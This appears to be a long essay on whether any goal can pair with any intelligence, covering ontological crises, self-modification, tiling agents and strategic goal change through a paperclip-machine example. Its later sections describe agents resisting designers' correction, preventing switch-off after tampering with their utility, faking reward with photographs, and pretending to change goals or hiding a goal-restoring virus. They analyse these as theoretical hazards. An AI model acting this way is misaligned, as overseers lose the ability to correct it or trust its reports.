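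Now suppose the 90% is an ordinary forecast, made after the warehouse was full on nine of ten days. A strike cuts off the supply of wire, and the warehouse is empty for the next 30 days. The machine has now seen a full warehouse on nine days out of 40, so its forecast falls to 22.5%. When the wire comes back, D is about 0.74 for running the factory and about 0.002 for leaving it idle. The machine leaves the factory idle because it has learned to expect an empty warehouse.

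Holding the expectation constant causes a different problem. If the machine keeps its forecast at 90% whatever happens, and then sees a camera image too blurred to show whether the warehouse is full, it will conclude that the warehouse probably is full and that it doesn't need to make more paperclips.

Working models usually avoid both problems by storing two sets of probabilities. Evidence updates the ones that predict what will happen (q in the formula), while the designer fixes the ones that represent what the agent prefers (p). The fixed probabilities then work much like a utility function, with ln p(o) as the utility of each observation. The match isn't exact, because a plan that was certain to fill the warehouse would have a D of about 0.11, and the machine would choose the plan with an 80% chance instead. But the designer can choose any p, including one that favours paperclips.

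In some models, experience changes the preferred distribution, and the agent comes to prefer whatever it has often observed. Learning facts changes what such an agent wants, but only because its designer made its preferences depend on the evidence.

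## What happens to a goal when the agent's concepts change

Conditionalization removes possibilities from a list the agent already has. But learning can replace the whole list, and then a goal that referred to something on the old list may not refer to anything on the new one.

In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that anything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston that escapes during burning. Suppose they had built a machine whose final goal was to have as much phlogiston as possible in its warehouse. The machine fills the warehouse with charcoal, which these chemists considered especially rich in phlogiston. Then it learns modern chemistry, in which burning is a reaction with oxygen and phlogiston doesn't exist.

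The machine could keep its goal unchanged. Every outcome without phlogiston would then be worth zero, so if the machine were certain that phlogiston did not exist, it would have no reason to prefer one action to another. If it still gave phlogiston a one-in-a-million chance of existing, it would act as if phlogiston existed, because otherwise its actions could not change the value of the outcome. It would keep collecting charcoal on the basis of a chemical theory it believed was almost certainly false.

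Alternatively, the machine could attach its goal to something that does exist, such as fuel, which the chemists thought was full of phlogiston, or nitrogen, which they called "phlogisticated air". A machine that chose fuel would keep its charcoal, while one that chose nitrogen would discard the charcoal to make room for the gas.

This is an extreme example of what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. The agent gets a better model of the world, but its goal isn't well defined in the new model. De Blanc's example is a machine that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and represents temperature as the movement of atoms. It then switches to a quantum model that may not include atoms.

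The paperclip machine has an easier problem than the phlogiston machine, because paperclips exist. But if its model describes the world as quantum fields, with no entry for paperclips, wire or steel, it has to work out which patterns in the fields are paperclips. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses a similar machine that makes diamonds. Its programmers could define diamond in terms of carbon atoms, carbon atoms in terms of protons, and protons in terms of quarks, but quarks might be made of unknown particles. Even if the programmers knew exactly what diamonds were, they might not know how to find them in a model that the machine had learned for itself.

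AIXI's goal stays the same when its concepts change, because the goal is to maximize rewards that arrive through its senses, and new theories don't change what those rewards are. For the same reason, an AIXI agent meant to make paperclips would settle for a photograph of them if the photograph produced the same reward.

### Matching the old model to the new one

De Blanc's method works for models with a finite number of states. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state that the agent can't see directly, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. The method looks for a translation φ, which gives each state in the new model a probability of corresponding to each state in the old one. The new utility of a state s is then an average of old utilities:

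U_new(s) = Σ φ(r given s) × U_old(r), summed over all old states r.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation ψ in the other direction. (He writes it φ⁻¹, although it needn't be an exact inverse.) The two translations should let either model stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict the same observations. So the method chooses φ and ψ to minimize

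Σ D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where the sums are over all actions. T₀ and T₁ are the old and new models' probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after an action, and A₀ and A₁ are their probabilities for each observation. D is the same measure of distance that the active-inference machine used for its warehouse, added up over all the starting states. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's explanation in words, because the printed formula multiplies matrices whose sizes don't fit.)

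His example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation that de Blanc's program found was roughly this:

| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model | New utility |
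| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which seems correct. But this goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the right end in both models. If it had wanted to stand on the second square, the new utilities would have been 0, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the middle square would have half-satisfied it.

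The two models also match poorly in the middle. If the agent starts on square 3, translates to the old model, moves right and translates back, it has a 36% chance of being on square 4, a 50% chance of being at the right end and a 14% chance of not having moved. If it moves right in the new model, it is certain to be on square 4. De Blanc's program searched by making small improvements from random starting points. It found several different solutions, and this was the best in ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

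One reader of the paper objected that averaging old utilities can produce a goal the agent wouldn't want. Suppose an agent wants to be as far to the right as possible on a line with ten positions, and then learns that each position consists of ten smaller ones. If every small position inherits the utility of the large one that contains it, the agent won't care whether it is at position 90 or 99. A utility that rises smoothly fits the old goal just as well, but the agent needs a further preference to choose it, such as one for smooth or simple utility functions. Someone replied that de Blanc's φ is probabilistic, so it can change gradually from one position to the next. This is possible, but it depends on the two models.

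### Eighteen deformed paperclips

The way a goal is translated into a new model can also determine what an agent does. Suppose that in the paperclip machine's old model everything either was a paperclip or wasn't, and each paperclip was worth 1 point. Its new model describes every bend in the wire. If the machine can make either ten perfect paperclips or eighteen deformed ones, its choice depends on how many points the translated goal gives a deformed one.

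| | Each deformed clip counts as 0.6 | Each deformed clip counts as 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make ten perfect clips | 10 | 10 |
| Make eighteen deformed clips | 10.8 | 3.6 |

Evidence may not be able to settle which number the machine should use. A machine that used 0.6 and one that used 0.2 could agree about how much the deformed clips weigh, how many pages they hold and when they will snap, and there may be no further fact for them to find. The machine with the sealed envelope, by contrast, was uncertain about a fact and could settle it by opening the envelope.

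De Blanc's criterion gives an answer, but it depends on what the machine measures. Suppose that in the old model a paperclip always holds a page and passes a visual inspection, while anything else always fails both tests. In the new model, a deformed clip holds a page 60% of the time and passes the inspection 20% of the time. If we consider only the term D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ), a machine that can test only grip will choose 0.6, and one with only a camera will choose 0.2. A machine that weights both tests equally will choose 0.4, which makes the deformed clips worth 7.2 points in total. It would make them only if it gave the grip test more than eight times as much weight as the visual inspection. Experiments can establish how often the clips pass each test, but they can't determine these weights.

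The reader who raised the problem of the ten positions also thought that evidence for a new model usually suggests how to translate the old one. For example, special relativity came with rules for combining velocities. This works for quantities that the old and new models share, but no theory of metal includes a rule for how much a bent paperclip counts toward the agent's goal.

Taylor thinks this is a general problem. Ideally, a new model would only add detail to the old one, so the translation would preserve the old structure exactly. But new models in physics haven't always worked that way. If you believe a house has certain rooms connected in a certain way, and it turns out to have more rooms connected differently, you have to warp your old map to make it fit. You could define a measure of warping and choose the translation with the least, but Taylor sees the choice of measure as more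 like a preference than something rationality could settle. A commenter replied that a general method might exist, and that the failure to find one so far is only weak evidence against it. That is fair, but we would also need a reason to use that method instead of the alternatives.

Another response is that the machine doesn't need an answer for every case. In a discussion of the *implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant suggests that we could leave unresolved whether a diamond taken apart molecule by molecule and reassembled is still the same diamond. Another worries that without a true boundary, a safety guarantee would not refer to anything. A paperclip machine that avoided doubtful cases by making only perfect clips would still be making a choice, because it would in effect be counting a deformed clip as worth less than 10/18 of a perfect one.

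### Rescuing the utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes a default rule for such choices. He imagines people who value heat for its own sake and then discover that it is the disordered motion of particles. He thinks they should value the motion just as they valued heat, since the motion *is* heat, rather than despair that the universe contains no real heat. His general rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should value Y as they valued X unless they have a reason not to. The rule is harder to apply if people had lumped the heat of a fire together with the heat of a chili pepper, because these turn out to be different.

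Some concepts are too mistaken to rescue directly. Suppose people had first decided that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that they valued the fluid. Yudkowsky would go back to the feelings about warmth they had before they adopted the theory and attach those to the motion of particles, rather than look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity.

The phlogiston machine can't do the same, because it had no feelings about fire before its designers gave it the theory. It is more like an alien species in Yudkowsky's essay whose members are born believing that right and wrong depend on the commands of an all-knowing Hive Queen. If they learn that she doesn't know everything, they have no earlier feeling to go back to. They might obey any queen who knows a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible.

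Yudkowsky offers his rule as advice about what to value, and doesn't claim that every rational agent must follow it. Someone who stops caring about warmth altogether is consistent, and so is someone who values the motion of particles. Neither has any reason to become like the other, so a confused person who only wants to be consistent could adopt either set of values. He and Taylor seem to agree on this.

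### Goals that are easier to translate

Some changes of concepts are easier to handle than this. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that people have treated several problems of different difficulty as one. One type is a change in how finely a model divides up the world, as in the corridor.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that some concepts are certain to translate between agents. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them using different hidden variables. Each agent's variable has to account for everything the two parts have in common, so that once you know the variable, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses,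 if and only if she could also work hers out from either part alone.

Anything Alice can learn from either part alone is information the parts share, and Bob's variable has to contain all of that information. But if she couldn't work out her variable from the left-hand part, Bob could use a complete description of that part as his variable, since it trivially accounts for what the parts have in common. He would then have no way to calculate hers.

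Temperature approximately meets these conditions. If a gas in a closed container has reached equilibrium, you can estimate its temperature from any reasonably large region, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of a distant one. De Blanc's temperature machine could therefore keep its goal under any later physical theory that made the same predictions about the gas and explained what the gas's regions have in common.

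The result is less reassuring for the paperclip machine. You can probably recognize a perfect paperclip from either half, so the concept should translate well for perfect clips. But a deformed clip may have one good half and one mangled half, which would suggest different answers about whether it is a paperclip. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow for small errors, so a few doubtful clips don't matter much. However, a machine trying to make as many paperclips as possible might find that doubtful ones take the fewest resources to make, and fill its warehouse with them.

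If the machine's goal is to make what its designer would call paperclips, it can ask. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study how to infer people's values from their feedback on an AI's behaviour. They assume that a person scores an outcome by measuring how strongly each of several features is present, multiplying by how much they like that feature and adding up the results. An AI may use different features. A "linear ontology translation" is a fixed set of weights that converts the AI's features into the person's. If the AI counts straight and bent clips separately, for example, the translation might be

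paperclips = 1 × straight clips + 0.6 × bent clips.

We can't tell from scores for batches of perfect clips whether the last weight is 0.6 or 0.2. But if the designer gives a batch of eighteen bent clips a score of 10.8, the weight must be 0.6. Lang and Forré prove a more general version of this. If the AI's model can represent both the person's values and the person's beliefs about what the AI did, and the feedback covers enough combinations of features, only one way of scoring outcomes fits the feedback. This holds even if the person sometimes misjudges what the AI did, as long as the model includes those mistakes.

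This turns translation into an ordinary learning problem, as with the sealed envelope. But it assumes that the designer's concept of a paperclip already gives every outcome a definite score. A designer who has never thought about bent paperclips might have to make up a score for them, and might choose a different one the next day.

### Whether new concepts push goals in one direction

Ngo argues that if the evidence doesn't settle how to translate a goal, simplicity will. More intelligent minds compress what they know, explaining many facts with a few principles. If they also compress their goals, they might end up wanting something extremely simple, such as to fill the universe with a tiny molecular pattern that means nothing to us. Ngo later added that a mind still needs to keep useful facts at hand. A park ranger who learns about evolution still remembers facts about the animals, but can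 organize them under general principles. Ngo expects agents to organize their goals in a similar way, because an agent that pursues its goal hard will keep running into borderline cases, and a principle deals with them more easily than a long list of exceptions.

A commenter objected that a goal with a shorter description isn't necessarily a simpler goal. A machine that has to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10 can describe its goal more briefly once it learns the concept of an even number, but it still picks the same numbers. The commenter expects most goals to survive in this way, with the agent reinterpreting them as faithfully as it can. Another commenter pointed out that goals seem to get more complicated as intelligence increases, from single-celled organisms to dogs to people.

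Ngo replied with the example of someone who wants to reach the edge of the Earth and then learns that the Earth is round. To keep exactly this goal, they would have to imagine a world with different laws of physics and fake photographs from space. It would be much simpler to want to go to space or the poles instead. In a milder case, we could define air as about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon, but then we would have to decide whether slightly different mixtures and pressures count. It would be simpler to care about gas in general.

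The two examples don't conflict, because the even numbers have an exact translation and the edge of the Earth doesn't. Paperclips are more like air. A machine that wants a simple rule might count any piece of wire that holds a page as a paperclip. But if such pieces were easier to make, a machine following that rule would make fewer of the clips that clearly satisfied its old goal. This gives it a reason to accept a more complicated rule. Ngo accepts that AIs would give up some intelligence to keep their current goals, and thinks this is reason enough to doubt that they would all end up with the simplest goals.

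Gillis (2016) argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* that a mind has to let its values drift if it is going to do original science. Gillis thinks people cope well with upheavals in their picture of the world because a human mind doesn't have a single fixed utility function. The person who gets coffee in the morning has slightly different priorities from the one who goes for a walk in the evening, and people also absorb the perspectives of others. When a new theory arrives, the mind responds to it from each of these perspectives and merges the results. If this is the only way to survive an ontological crisis, any mind capable of science will be free to drift towards whatever values attract minds in general. One candidate is keeping as many options open as possible. On this view, a machine that stayed fixed on paperclips couldn't do the radical thinking needed to understand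 us, so we could probably notice it and destroy it in time.

Gillis admits that this is little comfort, because a paperclip machine could drift to some other alien goal and become dangerous. The argument also makes a large assumption, that an agent whose concepts change must let its values drift. People cope this way, but that doesn't show that there is no other way. A machine could use quantum physics to predict what its factory will do and still use its old concept of a paperclip to count the output. It would need to revise that concept only for a case the concept didn't cover, such as a deformed paperclip, and such a case gives it no particular reason to start valuing options.

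### Which version of the thesis is affected

None of this refutes weak orthogonality. A machine could start out with an excellent understanding of physics and a utility function that already fits it, and so never have to translate anything. De Blanc also suggests that, before turning an agent on, programmers could translate its utility function into every model it might come to believe. Taylor suspects that some values may be incompatible with any realistic ontology, as the desire for phlogiston seems to be, but the desire for paperclips is much less confused.

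Changes in concepts pose more of a problem for the strong form because, as Arbital defines it, any special difficulty in continuing to pursue a goal counts against it. In Yudkowsky's example, aliens pay a person to make paperclips. That person and a machine that wants paperclips both need to know whether deformed clips count. The person can ask the aliens, but the machine may have nobody to ask. This needn't make the machine less efficient, because it can choose a numerical standard and get back to work. The need to translate goals into new concepts would refute the strong form only if translation took significantly more effort for some goals than for others. Agents with the harder goals would then also be at a disadvantage in any competition.

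An agent can reason well and still not keep the goal it was given. Two paperclip machines could start with the same goal, learn the same facts and make no mistakes, yet one could end up making perfect clips and the other deformed ones. Each could pursue its resulting goal self-consistently, but at most one would be doing what its designer intended.

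## Whether an agent that can change itself would keep its goal

The two machines that ended up making different kinds of paperclip didn't intend to change their goals, but a machine that can edit its own code could replace its goal deliberately. The usual argument that it wouldn't uses the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he judges the deaths it would lead to by his current values, not the ones the pill would give him.

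Bostrom makes the same argument about machines and calls the resulting motive goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent changes to that goal, though the argument applies only to final goals. Bostrom thinks that for software this motive is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself exactly has little reason to preserve any particular copy as long as some copy still has the goal.

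### Three ways to judge a new goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that the argument depends on how the agent is built. At each step, their agents choose both an action in the world and the utility function they will have from the next step on. The value of a choice has the form

Q = E[u(next step) + γ × V(all later steps)],

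where E is the expected value given the agent's beliefs, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. A designer has to decide which utility function u is, and whether the agent predicts its later actions from its present policy or from the policy it will have after the change.

Suppose the paperclip machine can either keep its goal and make 10 paperclips, or adopt a goal that scores every outcome 100. The new goal would give it no reason to make paperclips, so let's say it would make none.

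| Kind of agent | Utility function it judges by | What it expects to do after the change | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference | 10 | 100 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Go on making paperclips | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | The present one | Stop making paperclips | 10 | 0 |

The hedonistic machine changes its goal. The ignorant machine is indifferent to changing its goal because it doesn't realize that the change would affect what it does, so it might wreck itself by accident. Only the realistic machine reasons like Gandhi and keeps its goal.

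Everitt and colleagues describe an intelligent chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it set its utility to 1, whatever happens, by typing a command instead of a move. A hedonistic program would type the command. Afterwards it would only need to stop anyone from reversing the change, which could make it hard to switch off. A realistic program would not type the command, because it would see that doing so would make it stop trying to win at chess.

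Their main theorem is that a realistic agent will only rewrite itself in ways that are harmless by its original utility function. It might make its code run faster, for example, but the rewritten agent will choose as well as the original would have. An earlier proof by Bill Hibbard showed only that one of the agent's best policies leaves it unchanged, while the new theorem covers all of the best policies. The theorem holds for any goal, including making paperclips, as long as the utility function doesn't score the rewrites themselves. So a designer who could build a realistic agent could give it a stable desire for paperclips.

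The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each rewrite would do, which real agents usually won't. It also doesn't stop the chess program from tampering with the software that reports the score, or a paperclip machine from showing its camera photographs of paperclips. Stability can also be a problem, because a realistic agent with a badly specified goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to improve as it learned what people want, it will try to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning.

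We could also say that the hedonistic machine never wanted paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, take this view of a similar machine that tampers with an internal meter of its own success. In their view, its goal was always to get a high reading, and people were wrong about what it wanted. This makes goal preservation partly true by definition, because an agent counts as wanting paperclips only if it judges its future by the paperclips in it. But a designer who tries to build a paperclip machine could still build a hedonistic one by mistake.

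### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The argument for goal preservation is meant to apply to agents with any goal, so it is supposed to need only means-rationality.

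Suppose the paperclip machine will lose its goal overnight unless it presses a button on Monday. It doesn't press the button, so on Tuesday it no longer has the goal and makes no paperclips. On Monday it still had the goal, but it hadn't yet failed to make any. Southan and colleagues conclude that the machine never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, so dropping the goal breaks no rule of means-rationality. They don't predict that machines will drop their goals, or deny that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it.

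An obvious reply is that the machine is irrational on Monday, when it still wants there to be paperclips on Tuesday, knows that there won't be any unless it presses the button, and doesn't press it. If it had thrown away Tuesday's wire instead, everyone would call that a failure of means-rationality. Southan and colleagues agree about the wire but treat the goal as a special case, because an agent that gives up a goal never fails to achieve it while still holding it. But means-rationality requires an agent to take the means to its goals, whether or not it later counts as having failed. Someone who takes a foolish risk is likewise irrational when they take it, even if they get lucky later.

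The disagreement is partly about what a goal is. If having a goal just means intending to bring something about, an agent can drop the intention without obviously breaking any rule. The *Instrumental Rationality* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a madman who intends to start a nuclear war and knows that he must press a button to do so. Intending to press the button would make his intentions coherent, but so would giving up his intention to start the war. If a goal is instead a utility function over whole futures, the agent's choice on Monday is between a future with 10 paperclips and a future with none, and it has to press the button that day if it maximizes the function. The timing problem therefore doesn't threaten realistic agents, but it does show that we can't infer from an agent's competence at reaching its current ends that it will protect them.

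### Desires picked at random

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow asks how likely an agent is to preserve its desires if we know nothing about them. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives every possible world a random score for how much Sia wants it. Every world has the same expected score, and the scores are independent of one another.

Suppose Sia will choose between prizes A and B tomorrow, and today she can change her desires so that she will choose B. If she cares only about which prize she gets, she never has a reason to make the change. If she prefers A, the change would make her choose B instead, and if she prefers B, she would choose it anyway.

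She might also care about whether her desires change. If she keeps them, she can choose between "A with my old desires" and "B with my old desires". If she changes them, she gets "B with my new desires". When her scores for all three worlds come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that she keeps her desires is two in three. With ten prizes instead of two, the chance would be ten in eleven, because she would keep her desires in ten of the eleven possible worlds.

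This supports Bostrom's conjecture, though two in three is far from certain. The assumption that the scores are independent probably makes the result too weak for goals like making paperclips. A machine that cares only about the number of paperclips gives the same score to any two worlds with the same number, even if its own desires differ between them, so it is like the Sia who cares only about prizes. We can't use the model to predict what real AI systems will do, because nobody picks their desires at random. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument and concludes that the results support Bostrom's fears of catastrophe only weakly.

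### Trusting a successor

An agent may want to keep its goal and not know how. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that there is no deep difference between keeping your own goals the same over time and building a successor that shares them. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what they called the tiling agents problem, which is how an agent can make sure that its future selves will serve its goals. (The name compares a line of agents, each approving the next, to a pattern of repeated tiles.)

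Suppose the paperclip machine acts on a plan only if it can prove in a formal system, T, that the plan is good for paperclips. It wants to build a successor that will also act on proofs in T. It can't check all the successor's plans in advance, because the successor is meant to think of new ones. So it needs a general proof that if T proves a plan is good, the plan is good.

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that such proofs are almost never available. If T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true", then T can prove X itself. The argument goes roughly like this:

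1. Assume that T proves "if T proves X, then X is true".
2. Let L be a sentence that says "if T proves L, then X is true". Logicians know how to construct such sentences.
3. Suppose that T proves L. T can then also prove that it proves L, and by combining this with what L says it can prove X. By the first step, X is true.
4. T can carry out that reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then X is true". But this sentence is L, so T has proved L.
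5. T can verify that it has proved L, so it proves X.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". If the system trusted itself about every plan, it could prove that every plan is good, including a plan to throw all the wire into the sea.

A machine that uses a stronger formal system can trust a weaker one. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. A machine that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, but that successor can't approve another as strong as itself. A machine that starts with T₁₀ can have ten generations of descendants, each using a weaker system than the one before.

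Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), they constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent falls below a fixed level of deductive power. But the paper notes that a machine about to rewrite itself can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. The paper suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean putting some of its code off limits.

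Later researchers have tried changing the logic or giving up certainty. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that most of the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about their own reasoning, and offers two that don't. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that Löb's theorem may not apply to a system that makes estimates it can later revise. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor, over a limited period.

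Another result drops proof as the test for action. Abram Demski and two colleagues, Hsia and Rapoport, studied agents that use updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its response to each observation from the standpoint of its starting beliefs. As *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* reports, they proved that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, if it has coherent starting beliefs and knows all logical truths. The draft then tries to do without that impossible knowledge. It derives a bound of the form

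E(u given the best rewrite) ≤ E(u given the best ordinary action) + ε,

where ε measures the agent's errors in predicting its own later choices. These errors add up without multiplying, and under further assumptions their average shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

Löb's theorem seems to pose the same problem whatever an agent's goal is. If it acted only on proofs, a machine devoted to human happiness would have as much trouble trusting its successors as a paperclip machine would. Most real systems don't require proofs before they act. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning, not logic. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, describe coding agents that edit their own code and favour changes that raise their benchmark scores, although a high score is a poor guide to how much an agent's descendants will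 improve. Testing changes avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem but has its own risk. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that a system can get worse at its real objective while it improves on a stand-in for it, even if it never modifies its goal.

### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

The result about updateless agents assumes that a rewrite is worth exactly as much as the later choices it leads to. That assumption can fail if other agents respond to the rewrite itself, and most known exceptions to goal preservation arise this way.

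Bostrom lists four reasons an agent might change its goal. It might do so to make others trust it, or because others have preferences about what its goal is. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that is moved by compassion. Or part of its goal might take more resources to store than it is worth. If the paperclip machine's rules for paperclips made on Mars take up memory worth 5 paperclips, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the rules will ever gain it 1,000 paperclips, it should delete them.

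Developing the point about trust, Miller and colleagues expect a machine to change its goal when it thinks the change will serve its old goal, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal. For example, suppose a machine that wants thumbtacks has enough spare wire for 100 paperclips. It will give the wire to a machine that wants paperclips in return for a promise of 30 thumbtacks, which would use a fifth of the wire.

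| Paperclip machine's goal | Value of keeping the promise | Value of breaking it | Does it get the wire? | Paperclips made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paperclips only | 80 | 100 | No | 0 |
| Paperclips, minus 1,000 for a broken promise | 80 | −900 | Yes | 80 |

With its original goal, the paperclip machine would break the promise as soon as it had the wire. The thumbtack machine knows this and refuses to trade. If the paperclip machine visibly adopts the second goal, it gets the wire and makes 80 paperclips. That is a better result by its original goal, so a realistic agent would make the change.

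The same reasoning applies to threats and bargaining. A machine that would hate to give in to blackmail is a poor target for blackmailers. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that has made itself unable to bear receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other has made the same change. A paperclip machine that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips, so that they might make lots of them to hurt it and thereby serve its original goal.

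Being known to be honest can be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will go away, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who can't tell will only raid the fields. Suppose the machine loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows the machine can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so its silence reveals a weak one, and its average loss is 50. If everyone knows it can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and always raids, so the machine loses only 20.

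A change of goal that makes sense at the time can also lead to a later change that is disastrous by the original goal. Suppose that the paperclip and thumbtack machines form an alliance, and each agrees to give half weight to both products. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If war would leave 100 of each product and surrender would leave 400 thumbtacks and no paperclips, their shared goal gives war a score of 100 and surrender a score of 200. They surrender, and the machine that once wanted only paperclips now wants to get rid of them. When it first changed its goal, the paperclip machine could have prevented this by adding a rule against any further change that was worse by its original goal, but the thumbtack machine might then have trusted it less.

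An agent would best serve its original goal by pretending to change it, or by hiding a virus in itself that later changes the goal back. Other agents will look for evidence of the change that is hard to fake. If the goal does change, the agent will also hunt for the virus, because it no longer wants the old goal.

Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to "strong" orthogonality, but they use the term differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong thesis is that almost any intelligence can go with almost any goal in *every* environment, and their weak thesis is that almost every such pairing is possible in at least *some* environment. They think the strong thesis holds for a machine far more powerful than everyone else. A machine with a few powerful neighbours will probably modify its goal somewhat, and one among many evenly matched rivals may have to give up nearly all of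 it, unless they all agree to limit such changes.

These cases are a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's strong form, which compares a machine that wants paperclips with someone who makes them for pay. The paid person also has to persuade trading partners to trust them. A machine may not need to change its goal if it can commit itself another way. Gallow describes "resolute" agents, which choose the best plan at the start and stick to it even when a later step no longer looks worthwhile. A resolute paperclip machine that could prove it was resolute would get the wire and still want only paperclips.

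### Goals about the agent's own mind

Armstrong excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, but many such goals are possible. A brilliant machine could want to be stupid, though it might keep that goal after losing its intelligence. It could keep the goal longer if it first built another brilliant machine to keep it stupid. The second machine could stay brilliant indefinitely because its goal would be about the first machine's intelligence.

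In one of Gallow's examples, an agent called Sia stays intelligent but can achieve her goal only by letting it change. She starts out wanting only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right button, and pressing the right button makes her want only to press the left one again. If she protects her goal by pressing nothing, she never presses the left button. If she presses whichever button she wants to press at the time, five of her first ten presses will be of the left button.

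Other self-referring goals are impossible because they contradict themselves. For example, no agent could have a utility function that gives an outcome 1 if it gives that outcome 0, and 0 otherwise. This is true however intelligent the agent is, so it isn't evidence about how intelligence and goals are related. Skow's *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* describes a similar contradiction, which arises if a person's welfare is the total of their satisfied desires minus their frustrated ones. Someone whose other desires add up to −6 might also want, with a strength of 10, to be badly off, which means having a total below zero. If this desire is satisfied, the total is 4, so they aren't badly off and the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, the total is −16, so they are badly off and the desire is satisfied. But Skow thinks that someone could obviously have these desires, and blames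 the contradiction on the theory of welfare.

Some people think that self-reference causes trouble for ordinary goals too. A machine that acts on the physical world is part of that world, so its world model has to include itself. According to one argument, such a machine contains two optimizers, one that searches for good plans and one that keeps the world model accurate. A powerful enough search might corrupt the model so that it always predicts success, while a powerful enough model might mislead the search into making the world fit its predictions. On this view, the machine can't have just any goal, because its goal must include "don't break the world model" to avoid the first problem.

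But the paperclip machine already has an instrumental reason to protect its world model. If it considers corrupting the model, it predicts the results with its current model and sees that it would make fewer paperclips. The realistic agent reasons the same way about changing its goals. A machine that wants its *model* to contain as many paperclips as possible would corrupt it, but that is a different goal. The idea that the model might trick the search assumes that the model has aims of its own, like the daemons in Taylor's thought experiments, and a model that only makes predictions need not have any.

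## Which world model a goal requires

The paperclip machine has a reason not to corrupt its world model, but the model could still be incomplete or wrong. Most of the arguments so far have been about whether a mind that understands the world could have any goal. The converse question is whether an agent's goal determines what it has to know. A machine that is good at making paperclips presumably knows about wire, but it's less clear that it has to know about whales, or that its world model has to be true.

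### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. Each action in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state, and a world model here is an estimate of all these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences.

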